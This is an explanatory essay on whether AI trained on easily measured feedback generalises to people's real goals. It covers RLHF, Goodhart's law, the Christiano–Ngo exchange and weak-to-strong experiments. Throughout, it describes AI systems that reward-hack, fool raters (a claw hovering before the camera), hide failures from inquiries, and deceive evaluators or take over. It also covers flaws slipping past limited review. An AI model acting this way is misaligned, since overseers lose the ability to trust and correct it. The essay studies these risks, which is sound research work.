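# Whether AI trained on easily measured feedback will generalise to what people actually want

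## Training feedback, evaluation feedback and what people want

Developers build a modern AI system, such as a chatbot, in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a large neural network learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but doesn't reliably give useful answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has also gone through the second stage, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

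The second stage is post-training, much of which uses feedback. People or programs score the model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. A training run needs many scores, so each one has to be easy to obtain, and what people can score easily is often only a stand-in for what they want. Whether a model trained on the stand-in will do what people want is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them.

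### How feedback adjusts a model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Lambert breaks into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and use those choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict human preferences. Finally, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model to produce answers that score well.

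Raters choose between answers because writing ideal ones is hard work. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls collecting ideal answers at scale "prohibitively expensive and cognitively demanding" and notes that people are often better at picking the better of two responses than at writing one.

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired comparison, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Each answer gets a number $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

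$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have the same score, a rater is predicted to prefer either one with a 50% chance. If one scores 2 points higher, the chance that the rater prefers it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Truth, safety and the interests of the person who asked affect the scores only to the extent that they influenced the raters.

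Developers also deliberately limit the last step, typically by subtracting a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version. They do this because a model optimised too strongly for the reward model's score ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Lambert explains that the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective".

Some tasks allow an automatic check instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for the required format. On a maths problem with a definite answer, the model has to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, where a program can verify it. Code can be checked by running unit tests, as the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) explains. DeepSeek's researchers did not use learned reward models for these reasoning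 tasks because they had found such models open to reward hacking, in which the system being trained gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A check against a known answer leaves less room for reward hacking, but much of what people want from AI systems has no known answer to check against.

### Why the feedback has to be cheap

Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference label costs from about $1 to over $10, while a label from another AI model costs less than one cent. At $5 each, 100,000 human labels would cost $500,000, while the same number of AI labels would cost less than $1,000. Developers therefore have a strong reason to let one model grade another, and many do. A statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers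 an answer with the probability that an AI judge does. According to the review, it is still an open question how closely the AI judge matches human judgement and how its biases affect the model that learns from it.

Time is probably a tighter limit than money. Reinforcement learning usually runs in rounds. In each round the model acts, receives scores and is updated, and the updated model acts in the next round. If judging an action took a year, the second round could not start until a year later. A developer could run thousands of these judgements in parallel, but they would all concern the same early version of the model. A reward model avoids the delay by predicting the judgement instantly, and an automatic check also avoids it, but both replace the slow judgement with something quicker.

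### A system asked to reduce crime

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) pairs goals that are easy to measure with similar goals that are harder to measure, such as reducing reported crimes and actually preventing crime. Paul Christiano was the lead author of a 2017 paper that did much to establish RLHF.

Suppose a city gives a capable AI system the job of reducing crime. The system assigns patrols, advises commanders, runs the reporting line and drafts notices to the public. The city could judge whether the system is doing well in three ways, any of which might be unreliable.

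Training feedback is feedback that is easy enough to collect repeatedly and use to change the model. The number of crimes reported each week is an example. It takes almost no effort to collect, every district supplies it, and an algorithm can use each new figure to adjust the system.

After a year the city also holds an inquiry. Investigators survey households about crimes that nobody reported, go through hospital admissions, interview officers and compare the city with its neighbours. This is evaluation feedback: slower, costlier and more careful, and the city uses it to decide whether to keep the system running. Its horizon, the time between an action and the judgement of its results, is a year instead of a week. (The split between training and evaluation feedback comes from a 2021 exchange between Christiano and Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, who called them type 1 and type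 2.)

The residents want to be safe. This underlying goal differs from both the weekly count and the inquiry's findings, however thorough the inquiry is.

Training feedback, evaluation feedback and what people want usually move together. If the system catches a gang of burglars, reports fall, the household survey finds fewer burgled homes, and people are safer. But a reporting form that takes an hour to fill in would also reduce the weekly count, without preventing any burglaries. The household survey should detect that. *What failure looks like* describes law enforcement that goes further, hiding information about its own failures and creating a false sense of security. A survey is less likely to detect this, because the people answering it wrongly feel safe.

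### Generalisation of skill and of motivation

Any system in real use meets situations that its training did not include. Generalisation is how a trained model behaves in them. The crime system might be trained on two years of ordinary weeks and then face a riot or a new kind of fraud.

Feedback directly constrains a model only in the cases where somebody gave it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two versions of a network can both do well on everything in training and still behave differently on new cases. Which version a developer gets depends partly on what kinds of solution the network and training method favour, and partly on chance, such as the network's random starting values.

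A model can fail in a new situation because it no longer knows what to do, or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. The first is a failure to generalise skill, and the second is a failure to generalise motivation, where the model keeps its know-how but no longer aims at the same thing.

An agent can earn rewards in training without learning the goal its designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places the character could reach, the agent still dodged and jumped well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. Going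 right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the feedback, though entirely correct, could not distinguish between the two goals.

In that case, the researchers made the agent much better at going for the coin by placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels. This fix was easier because they knew where the coin was.

Failures of motivation can do more harm than failures of skill. Shah and colleagues examined an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its past rewards. An agent that stood still would usually have scored about zero. More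 skill does not necessarily help. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a system with a faulty goal may use a better understanding of its surroundings to plan more competently towards that goal.

The word "motivation" applies only loosely to a network, but the argument doesn't need a strict definition. Shah and colleagues count a model as having a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, whether or not anything inside it resembles a desire. In that sense, a chatbot that learned from human ratings might have the goal of giving honest answers. It might instead have the goal of giving whatever answer the training process will score highest, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy.

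Outside toy settings, it is often hard to tell whether a system failed because it lacked skill or because it had the wrong goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that this is partly because a wrong goal may itself lead to incompetent behaviour. If the city became more dangerous under the crime system, residents could not easily tell whether the system was bad at protecting them or was competently pursuing a different goal.

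### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once it becomes a target. The measure was informative because of how people behaved when its value had no consequences for them, and making it a target changes that behaviour.

Simple arithmetic shows why optimisation does this. An action's measured score is $M = G + E$, where $G$ is what the action does for the real goal and $E$ is everything else that affects the score. Searching many actions for the highest $M$ selects for both $G$ and $E$. If the two vary independently with the same bell-shaped spread, an action that scores 4 points above average can be expected to be only 2 points above average in $G$, with the other 2 points coming from $E$.

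In this mild case, the goal still improves, but by less than the score suggests. The outcome is worse when the search reaches actions that raise $E$ enormously or raise it at the expense of $G$. Shutting down the reporting line would cut reported crime more than any patrol could. A human police chief might never seriously consider it, but nothing steers a system that tries a very large number of strategies and keeps the ones that score well away from it unless the system's training happens to do so. The concern in *What failure looks like* is based on this widening of the search.

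The problem is familiar enough that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers Goodhart's law in its chapter on RLHF, under the same heading as reward hacking. Ngo and colleagues describe an early case in which a simulated claw was being trained with human ratings to grasp a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked as if it were grasping the ball, and the raters rewarded it. The raters' feedback was mistaken, whereas the CoinRun agent went wrong even though its feedback was always correct. The crime system could fail in either way. It might learn to suppress reports because doing so was rewarded, or it might learn some other aim that happened to coincide with low counts during training.

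If a model generalises well from easily measured training feedback to slower, more careful evaluation feedback, is that enough reason to expect it to pursue what people actually want?

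## The argument that success on measurable feedback does not carry over

Christiano's answer is no. He worked it out in 2021 while defending an essay he had written two years earlier.

### From a 2019 essay to a 2021 comment thread

*What failure looks like* describes two ways that AI could go wrong. In the first, human reasoning about what future we want, which now steers society, gradually loses influence to machine reasoning that developers have shaped by trial and error. Trial and error works best for goals that someone can measure. Firms, governments and individuals who pursue measurable goals also tend to do better than others, so they control a growing share of resources. The future drifts away from what people intended, perhaps with no single moment of collapse. In the second, AI systems acquire a drive for influence, behave well while that helps them, and then take control. Christiano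 expects a messy mixture of the two.

In 2021 Ngo wrote a post about the risks from narrow AI systems, which do particular jobs without broad plans of their own. He took the first part of Christiano's essay to be about such systems, and objected that they could not do what Christiano described. A law enforcement system that stops surveys from revealing its failures would have to plan over long periods against creative human opposition. A narrow model would be hard to train on whether a certain kind of extortion will get someone arrested a few months later. Ngo argued that if a system were general enough to do all this, developers should find it easier to teach it a vague goal, just as people can follow vague instructions.

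Christiano replied in the comments that he had never meant narrow systems. Both parts of his essay are about systems that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals. Sam Clarke's very short summary of the essay for newcomers accordingly begins with "many agentic AI systems", meaning systems that pursue goals. Ngo added a note to his post saying he no longer fully endorsed that section.

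Ngo expected developers to train capable systems on tasks with quick feedback and then use them on tasks whose results take years to appear. He saw little reason why a system that understands the world well would favour easily measured goals on the longer tasks. Christiano agreed that this was the key point and that his essay had glossed over it. He answered it over several comments.

### The argument in four steps

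1. Training feedback and evaluation feedback are the same kind of thing in different amounts, or at least developers can arrange for them to be.
2. A model that generalises well can cross a difference of amount, so it can get from training feedback to evaluation feedback.
3. The underlying goal is a different kind of thing, which people can't even define cleanly.
4. So a model's success in getting from training feedback to evaluation feedback is little evidence that it will pursue the underlying goal.

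Christiano supports the claim about amounts by comparing horizons. If training already works for horizons from one second to one month, it has covered about six tenfold increases, since a month is about 2.6 million seconds. Going from one month to two years is a factor of 24, or roughly one more tenfold increase.

He also expects developers to work hard at closing the gap. They will have many records of deployed systems that did badly on slow evaluation, and they can simulate more. They can train a separate network to predict the result of the slow evaluation, which is often much easier than producing the sophisticated behaviour itself. For the crime system, this network might use a week of the system's decisions to predict what the inquiry will find at the end of the year, and the system could then train on that prediction every week.

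The second step depends on the word "well". Christiano said that whether models will generalise from short horizons to long ones is a wide open empirical question. Experiments can address it, because developers can wait a year and check the results.

The third step would hold even if the inquiry had a hundred times its budget, because a system could still produce good findings either by making the city safe or by getting better at controlling what investigators see. Christiano wrote that appearing to a human to achieve X is closely related to achieving X, but a model can learn to appear to achieve X without learning to achieve it. It is open to dispute whether what people want is so hard to define.

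### What the conclusion claims

Christiano claims that success on measurable feedback does not imply good generalisation, which is weaker than predicting that models will generalise badly. In the same thread, he said that he often finds himself arguing that the chance of "some nice generalization", if people really try, is at least 25% or 50%. He was also happy to take the pessimistic side and argue that the chance is at most 50% or 75%. He gave these rough figures in a comment and did not derive them. Elsewhere in the thread, he wrote that techniques for getting models to pursue things people can't easily measure would most likely succeed, and that his essay was about what happens if they fail.

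It may seem odd to give good generalisation an even chance and also hold that passing an evaluation is little evidence of it. Some invented numbers make the two compatible. Suppose that a developer considers three motives a new model might have, and that models with these motives pass a careful evaluation at different rates:

| The model's motive | Probability before the evaluation | Chance of passing | Probability after a pass |
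|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the underlying goal | 30% | 95% | 47% |
| Do whatever evaluators will rate highly | 30% | 95% | 47% |
| Something else, which usually shows | 40% | 10% | 7% |

The pass nearly rules out the motives that would usually be detected, which raises the probability that the model pursues the underlying goal from 30% to 47%. But pursuing the goal and pleasing the evaluators were equally likely before the pass, and they still are. "Little evidence" therefore understates the overall update, though it is accurate for the comparison between these two motives, which is the one that worries Christiano.

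He made this comparison himself, without numbers. He wrote that people can never train for the good generalisation and can't even evaluate which training techniques produce it, because the bad generalisations he had in mind would also look good over long horizons. These include a model with some unrelated aim that behaves well because doing so is useful to it. Such a model would need its own row, with a high chance of passing.

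### Ratings after a week, a year and a century

Christiano also offered Ngo an easier version of the problem. In this version, training feedback is people's evaluations of what a system did, made one week afterwards. Evaluation feedback is their evaluations after one year, and what people really want is a good evaluation after 100 years. Everything in this version is defined, and anyone who could wait a century could measure the goal.

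Christiano thinks this would be a much better situation than the real one. Even so, he put a significant probability on getting systems that work at the one-year horizon but not indefinitely.

The jump from a week to a year is a factor of 52 and the jump from a year to a century is a factor of 100, so size can't be the main difference between them. Developers can do much more about the first jump. They can build 20 versions of a system, run each for a year and keep the ones that people still rate highly. They can also select for good results at two years and add a small amount of two-year data to the training. Christiano thinks this makes the worry greater, because success at one or two years might then come from this selection and training, and developers can't select versions by their ratings after 100 years.

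Suppose one version of the crime system pays for extra patrols by closing youth clubs and drug clinics, while another keeps them open. The extra patrols might earn the first version better ratings both after a week and after two years. The harm from the closures might appear only when the children who would have used the clubs are adults. A developer who chooses between the versions by their ratings after two years would keep the one that closed the clubs.

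This example partly conflicts with Christiano's own wording. Going from one year to 100 years is a difference of degree, yet he doubts that models will reliably generalise across it, so generalisation can be doubtful without any difference of kind. The more important distinction may be whether anyone can check how models generalised and reject the training methods that failed. Developers can do this with evaluation feedback but not with the underlying goal, either because they would have to wait 100 years or because the goal has no definition.

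Christiano then asked why Ngo was optimistic. Ngo might believe that whatever carries over from a week to a year will generally carry over to longer periods too, in which case they could discuss how generalisation tends to work in practice. Or he might believe that being helpful is an especially natural motive for a mind, which would need a separate argument.

Ngo thought the point about how far generalisation extends mattered more, but he applied a lower standard. He wrote that it is hard to think about a system staying aligned indefinitely, and he preferred to ask whether a system that generalises from one week to one year would become misaligned enough to cause disasters. He thought that a system people had mainly used for separate jobs would have to be badly misaligned before it systematically deceived them.

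That is a reasonable reply to the fear of a sudden takeover, but a weaker reply to the fear of slow harm, because the system that closed the youth clubs did not need to deceive anyone.

### Which gap is wider

A third participant in the thread suggested that the dispute depended on whether evaluation feedback is closer to training feedback or to people's true goals. If it is closer to training feedback, a model's success in generalising from one to the other is relatively weak evidence that it will generalise to the true goals, and Goodhart's law still applies. If it is closer to the true goals, training has optimised only very weakly for the evaluation score, so the score should keep tracking what people want.

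The commenter argued that developers design training feedback so that the resulting models do well under evaluation, which makes the two kinds of feedback more similar. But the commenter also argued that evaluation feedback can be something like 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive, because developers need it only once rather than many times, as in training. If a training label costs $5, developers could spend $5,000 to $50,000 on one evaluation judgement.

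Ngo thought the gap was wide. He wanted evaluation feedback to include whatever leads people to withdraw a system after release, so it can draw on long horizons. He also expected whole academic disciplines, with thousands of people working for years, to study the effects of the most powerful systems. Christiano expected a much smaller gap. He thought it quite realistic, for instance, to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. Such examples would help, but people's past plans contain few of the tricks that only a machine would think of, and a model trained to predict ratings from them could be badly wrong about those tricks.

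They also disagreed about what developers are aiming at. Ngo said that developers design training feedback to make models do well on the true goals, and that evaluation matters only so far as it is closely related to those goals. If it is, he thought, it would be strange for a model to learn to do well on the evaluation without also learning the goals. Christiano answered that evaluation feedback is by definition people's best attempt to estimate how well a model is doing what they care about, and that whenever developers choose a method because it gets good results, they are judging the results by this feedback.

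Asking which things are "closer" may make Ngo's position look better than it is. If the weekly crime count, the inquiry and real safety all lay on one line, a sufficiently expensive inquiry would end up next to real safety. But safety may differ in kind from any finding about it, in which case spending more on the inquiry would make it harder to fake, though some fakes might go undetected however much was spent.

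### Evaluations the model has not trained on

Ngo's most direct reply was that a model won't game evaluation feedback it has never trained on. The crime system has had thousands of chances to learn which actions lower the weekly count, but none to learn which actions mislead a household survey. So even if its goal is low counts over much longer periods, the survey should expose it.

This works well against tricks that a model learns by practice, but less well against a model that aims at whatever its judges would rate highly, because such a model only needs to understand how its judges work. Christiano thought that models in 2021 were already responding to quirks of the labelling process and could build simple models of how people oversaw them. He also doubted that developers would keep evaluation feedback out of training. He thought that if a model already knew everything it needed to about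 the world, and only its motivation remained to be selected, a very small amount of data might be enough for it to do well under evaluation.

Ngo then argued that the more training differs from evaluation, the fewer motives would lead an AI to do well on both but badly by the standard of what people would ideally prefer. One motive that would lead it to do well on both is following instructions. Another is doing what the instruction-giver would rate highly, but Ngo said this would have to be quite a specific version of that motive, covering slow, real-world evaluations very unlike the ones in training.

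In the invented example above, Ngo's claim means that a wide gap lowers the chance that a model that aims to please evaluators will pass. If that chance fell from 95% to 30%, a pass would raise the probability that the model pursues the underlying goal to 69% instead of 47%.

Christiano did not think the pleasing motive was so special. He thought a very natural version of "follow instructions" is to do whatever the instruction-giver would rate highly, and that this is, if anything, better specified than following the spirit of the instructions. A model that followed instructions without regard for what the training process rewards would probably score significantly worse in training. Another reason Ngo expected the obedient motive is that a model sees its instructions during training but need not see its rewards.

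Neither Ngo nor Christiano could show which motive training favours. But Ngo's point about the gap limits Christiano's argument. If the gap is narrow, models can generalise across it easily, so their success is little evidence of their motives. If it is wide, fewer models succeed, and developers have better reason to trust those that do, provided that the slow evaluation catches at least some of the models that only want to please.

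### Slow trials and deliberate design

Ngo also argued that year-long evaluations would do little to shape AI systems. He wrote that running systems for a long time and picking the best is "a very weak force", and that almost all human optimisation comes from intentional design combined with rapid trial and error over days or weeks.

Some arithmetic supports Ngo's argument. A developer who runs 32 versions of a model for a year and keeps one gets as much information from that choice as from five yes-or-no answers, since $2^5 = 32$. A set of 100,000 comparisons between pairs of responses can supply up to 100,000 such answers, though many will be redundant. If year-long trials supply so little information, a model is unlikely to have learned from them to look good after a year. Ngo concluded that if a model does generalise from a week to a year, it is probably because developers designed a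 training procedure that produces lasting alignment, or because the model is deceiving them.

Christiano agreed that people can reason about training, but he doubted that this reasoning is an important part of how developers will proceed. He expected them to try several strategies and see what works. A capable system may understand what it is doing, he said, but the people choosing it don't, so they have to choose by trial and error.

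Christiano suggests that only a model's motivation may remain to be selected. Five yes-or-no answers are too few to teach a model how a city works, but if it already knows, they are more than enough to choose between two motives. They could select the motive people want if the answers differed between a model that pursues the underlying goal and one that pursues good ratings, but he argues that they don't.

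The possibility of deception also limits how much comfort Ngo's conclusion gives. He expected misaligned systems that do well under evaluation to do so mainly by deceiving people, and he found it hard to picture a system doing that without also deciding to take over. This is an objection to the slow drift in the first part of Christiano's essay, but it doesn't make passing an evaluation more reassuring, since a deceptive system would also pass.

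### What makes a generalisation natural

Christiano often spoke of the natural way for a model to extend what it learned. Ngo complained that the argument relied heavily on this idea and that, as far as he knew, nobody had explored it. Christiano agreed that the idea was critical and that his essay had not really explored it.

In the thread he relied mainly on examples. He asked whether there is really little reason to expect a model that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes to predict well over 1,000. He also pointed to evolution, which gave people some desires that look like extensions of reproductive fitness, such as wanting children even in unfamiliar surroundings and caring about their legacies, and others that look like random by-products. He thought animal breeding was one of the best comparisons available, and that it suggested producing a motive like helpfulness is plausible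 but challenging.

Ngo accepted that prediction might carry over, since it is such a simple and general idea, but he did not think most tasks were like it. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing it over a year, so success at the short task does little to define the long one. He expected developers to have enough varied examples to specify "follow instructions" reasonably well, but not "reduce reports of crime". Christiano replied that this gives no reason to expect obedience rather than the pursuit of ratings, since over long horizons both are equally unlike anything in training.

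Christiano argued that many models would extend their goals to longer horizons by pursuing something closely related to their short-term goals. Ngo pointed out that the goals people intended are also closely related to those short-term goals. Being related to what happened in training therefore doesn't favour either side. Ngo relied on the same unexplained idea when he said it seemed "much more natural" for a model's goals to concern human intentions than human ratings.

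The lack of an account of naturalness would be a serious problem for anyone who confidently predicted that models will pursue ratings. It is a smaller problem for the four-step argument, which requires only that pursuing ratings is a real possibility and that the evaluation doesn't rule it out. By the end, Ngo's and Christiano's views were not far apart. Ngo had no strong opinion on how likely this kind of generalisation was. Christiano thought it more likely than Ngo did, but wasn't sure they had a big quantitative disagreement.

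### Why the wrong goal may be easier to learn

If a model can pass an evaluation and its motive is still uncertain, it matters whether the other motives it might have are harmless. In a 2020 essay on what he calls inaccessible information, Christiano gave a reason to think they aren't. He counts a fact as accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right also reports that fact. Other facts are inaccessible, even if the model relies on them. For example, a model might predict what someone will say by representing what they are thinking, and still have no way of describing those thoughts to anyone.

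To use AI to plan for human flourishing, people need one particular quantity to be accessible, which is how far a plan leads to flourishing. Danger requires much less, because it can arise from any long-term goal that gaining influence would help a system achieve. One of Christiano's examples is total reward over the next 50 years, which a model might learn to predict by extrapolating from total reward over the next 50 minutes. Another is any quantity that happens to fit the way the model represents the world.

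Suppose there are 20 such goals, each with an independent 10% chance of being accessible, and flourishing also has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of the 20 is accessible is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

The real imbalance could be much smaller. The chances are surely not independent, since a training method that makes one long-term goal accessible may do the same for many others, including the one people want. Developers will also be trying to reach that goal. And a model could represent a goal without pursuing it. Christiano treated it as a separate question whether anyone would build a system that pursues such a goal, on purpose or by accident.

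The imbalance also matters only if systems that use inaccessible facts outcompete people who can't. Christiano asks the reader to imagine a company that makes every decision by A/B test, trying two versions of something and keeping the one with better numbers. It would run down everything the tests didn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, and its research would stall. He fears that people who rely on checkable proxies would lose to AI systems that also use inaccessible facts, just as this company would lose to an ordinary one.

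Ngo drew a more hopeful lesson from similar cases in 2021. He argued that a firm that pursues revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that pursues sustainable growth, so pursuing crude measures is a disadvantage in the real world. Christiano replied that earning money, gaining users and surviving over the long term are also easily measured goals, and that firms succeed partly because these goals are continuous with their short-term measures. If he is right, pursuing short-sighted measures is a disadvantage, but pursuing measurable long-term goals still brings more success than pursuing goals people can't measure. That depends on whether models can extend what they learn from short horizons to long ones, and Christiano wrote in the 2020 essay that he didn't know whether they would.

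## Generalising from cheap feedback to costly feedback

Experiments can test the first half of Christiano's argument, the step from training feedback to evaluation feedback. Since 2023, researchers have measured several gaps between the two. Models usually generalise across part of the gap, and how far they generalise varies a lot with the task and the size of the gap.

### How one judgement can be better than another

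Christiano and Ngo talked mostly about horizon, but judgements can also improve with more care or expertise. In the crime example, the city could wait a year instead of a week before judging a patrol plan. It could also keep the weekly schedule but have someone spend a day on each plan instead of a minute, or have a criminologist judge the plans. All of these cost more, so cost is a rough summary of the other scales. It's only rough because money can pay for more and better reviewers but can't make a year's consequences arrive in a week.

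Feedback can be strong in expertise but weak in how long the evaluator has observed the results, or the reverse. For example, a criminologist may judge a plan before anyone carries it out, while residents with little expertise may judge it after living with it for a year. So if a model generalises from novice judgements to expert ones, that is only weak evidence that it will generalise from feedback given after a week to feedback given after a year.

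### How far two years is from a month

Christiano measured time horizons by ratio. On that scale, the range from one second to one month spans about 6.4 orders of magnitude (tenfold increases), and extending it to two years adds about 1.4 more. Training that works at every horizon up to a month therefore covers 82% of the range up to two years when measured by ratio, but about 4% when measured in days.

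The ratio is the better guide if a model can learn how tasks change as they get longer and apply that pattern again. Christiano gave the example of a model that predicts events one day ahead. He expected it to fail at first when asked about 10 or 100 days ahead, but to improve greatly with moderate extra training.

Even a moderate amount of data may be hard to get at long horizons. Ten years of one city's records contain about 3,650 days and 120 months, but only five non-overlapping two-year periods. Records from many cities would help, as would the 10,000 historical plans Christiano suggests.

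A small ratio also proves little by itself. A century is only 1.7 orders of magnitude longer than two years, and Christiano doubted that models would reliably generalise that far.

### Whether a longer task is the same task

Ngo objected that extending the duration of a task often turns it into a different one. He wrote that increasing someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, while doing it over a year might mean carrying out original research. The system for reducing reported crime might answer a few calls in ten minutes, but over ten years it would have to deal with recruitment, budgets and elections.

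Christiano agreed that making money over 100 minutes is very different from making money over a year. But he thought the 100-minute task was almost useless for the same reason, except in fields such as day trading, where market prices immediately show what a position is worth. He expected developers to push towards longer horizons because the useful tasks are long. Those tasks involve preparing for the future and gaining influence that can serve many purposes, and he thought any task long enough to involve both would resemble even longer ones.

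That reply is plausible, but it weakens the arithmetic. Suppose tasks start to require this kind of preparation at about one week. Then the model learns little about planning from tasks across most of the 6.4 orders of magnitude between a second and a month. The relevant training covers only the last 0.6 or so, from a week to a month, and the model has to extend what it learned by another 1.4, which is more than twice that range.

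Christiano's case is therefore much stronger if developers can train at horizons of several months. He thought there was close to a 50% chance that training at useful horizons would be far too expensive. Ngo doubted that such training could help an agent that did not already have robust motivations, since it would never find rewards that arrive only after a long time.

Temporal-difference learning, which Christiano mentioned, avoids some of the delay. The crime system would estimate every minute how safe the city will be at the end of the year, and training would move each estimate towards the one made a minute later. When the inquiry reported, its finding would correct the last estimate, and repeated training would spread the correction back to earlier ones. The system would get feedback every minute, but the accuracy of that feedback would still depend on a few real findings.

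### The price of checking an action

Scalable oversight refers to techniques that let people judge an AI's actions even when the AI is very smart and knowledgeable. It is usually illustrated with an AI so advanced that people can't understand what it is doing. Shlegeris (2024) argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that a more ordinary case is more central. In this case, people could understand any one of the AI's actions if they investigated it for long enough, but the AI takes too many actions for them to investigate every one.

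Suppose a coding agent submits 10,000 changes a month and an expert needs 20 hours to find a well-hidden security flaw in one of them. Checking every change that thoroughly would take 200,000 hours a month, or about 1,250 full-time experts. The developer has to spend less time on each change, and will miss some flaws that an expert could have found in 20 hours.

Shlegeris applied this to the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, many of which he expected to be not much smarter than people. He found it very plausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape a review on the budget available for a single action, but implausible that it would escape one that used the whole project's budget. He accepted that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, since a review that costs more than the entire project might as well be impossible.

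His argument supports Christiano's claim that training and evaluation feedback differ in amount, and suggests that the difference could shrink. If larger models learn more from each label, developers may do best to buy fewer, much more expensive labels. For $5 million, they could buy a million labels at $5 each or a thousand at $5,000 each, and $5,000 is within the range suggested in the 2021 thread for evaluation feedback.

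More money helps less when the problem is delay. Shlegeris distinguished oversight that produces too few labels from oversight that produces them too late, a delay that can leave agents waiting for approval and makes training less effective. Hiring more reviewers can speed up a slow review, but it doesn't make the consequences of a patrol plan appear any sooner.

The quantitative view also assumes that enough investigation will show how good an action is. When a commenter asked what it would mean to understand an action, the replies used the example of an AI that submits a code change. The reviewer has to know enough to tell how good the submitted change is, but doesn't have to know the best possible one. The assumption is fair for a bug fix but much less safe for a plan that reshapes how a city is policed. Christiano would say that people could investigate such a plan indefinitely and still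 be judging only how good it looks.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

People will increasingly have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studied this gap in expertise before it became extreme, by using small language models to supervise large ones.

They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, which made it a competent but error-prone supervisor. It then labelled new examples, and the researchers trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could have done. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

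$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Here "weak" is the supervisor's performance, "weak-to-strong" is the performance of the large model it supervised, and "strong ceiling" is the performance of the copy that had correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the supervised model 75% and the copy 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. If the supervised model only matched its supervisor, the PGR would be zero.

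The students beat their supervisors in almost every case, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap in some pairs of similar size, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. The worst results came from training reward models on the data OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

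A student can outdo its supervisor because it has already learned a lot in pretraining. The labels only have to indicate which of its existing abilities people want it to use, not teach it the task. Christiano had made a similar suggestion about motivation.

The researchers could strengthen this effect by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On some tasks, however, the added reward made the results worse.

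Students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned to reproduce the supervisor's labels more exactly. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers. With unlimited data and no countermeasures, the student should eventually imitate its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero.

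In most respects, the cheap and costly feedback in this experiment differ in degree, since a question about the sentiment of a review has the same correct answer whether a weak or a strong model labels it. But a student can learn to imitate its supervisor's errors instead of answering correctly, so the experiment is also a small model of the difference in kind between pleasing a judge and doing what people want. Encouragingly, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did.

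Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why real conditions may be harder than their experiment. First, future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may imitate their human supervisors more easily than the students did, which had no special practice at predicting the small language models that supervised them. Second, the students had been trained on human text that covered many of the tasks, and knowledge beyond the human level may be harder to draw out.

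During development, the researchers checked their methods against correct answers many times, which nobody will be able to do for the underlying goal, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. For the reward models, the "correct answers" were human preferences. A PGR of 100% would have meant predicting perfectly which answers people rate highly, but those answers might not have been good for them.

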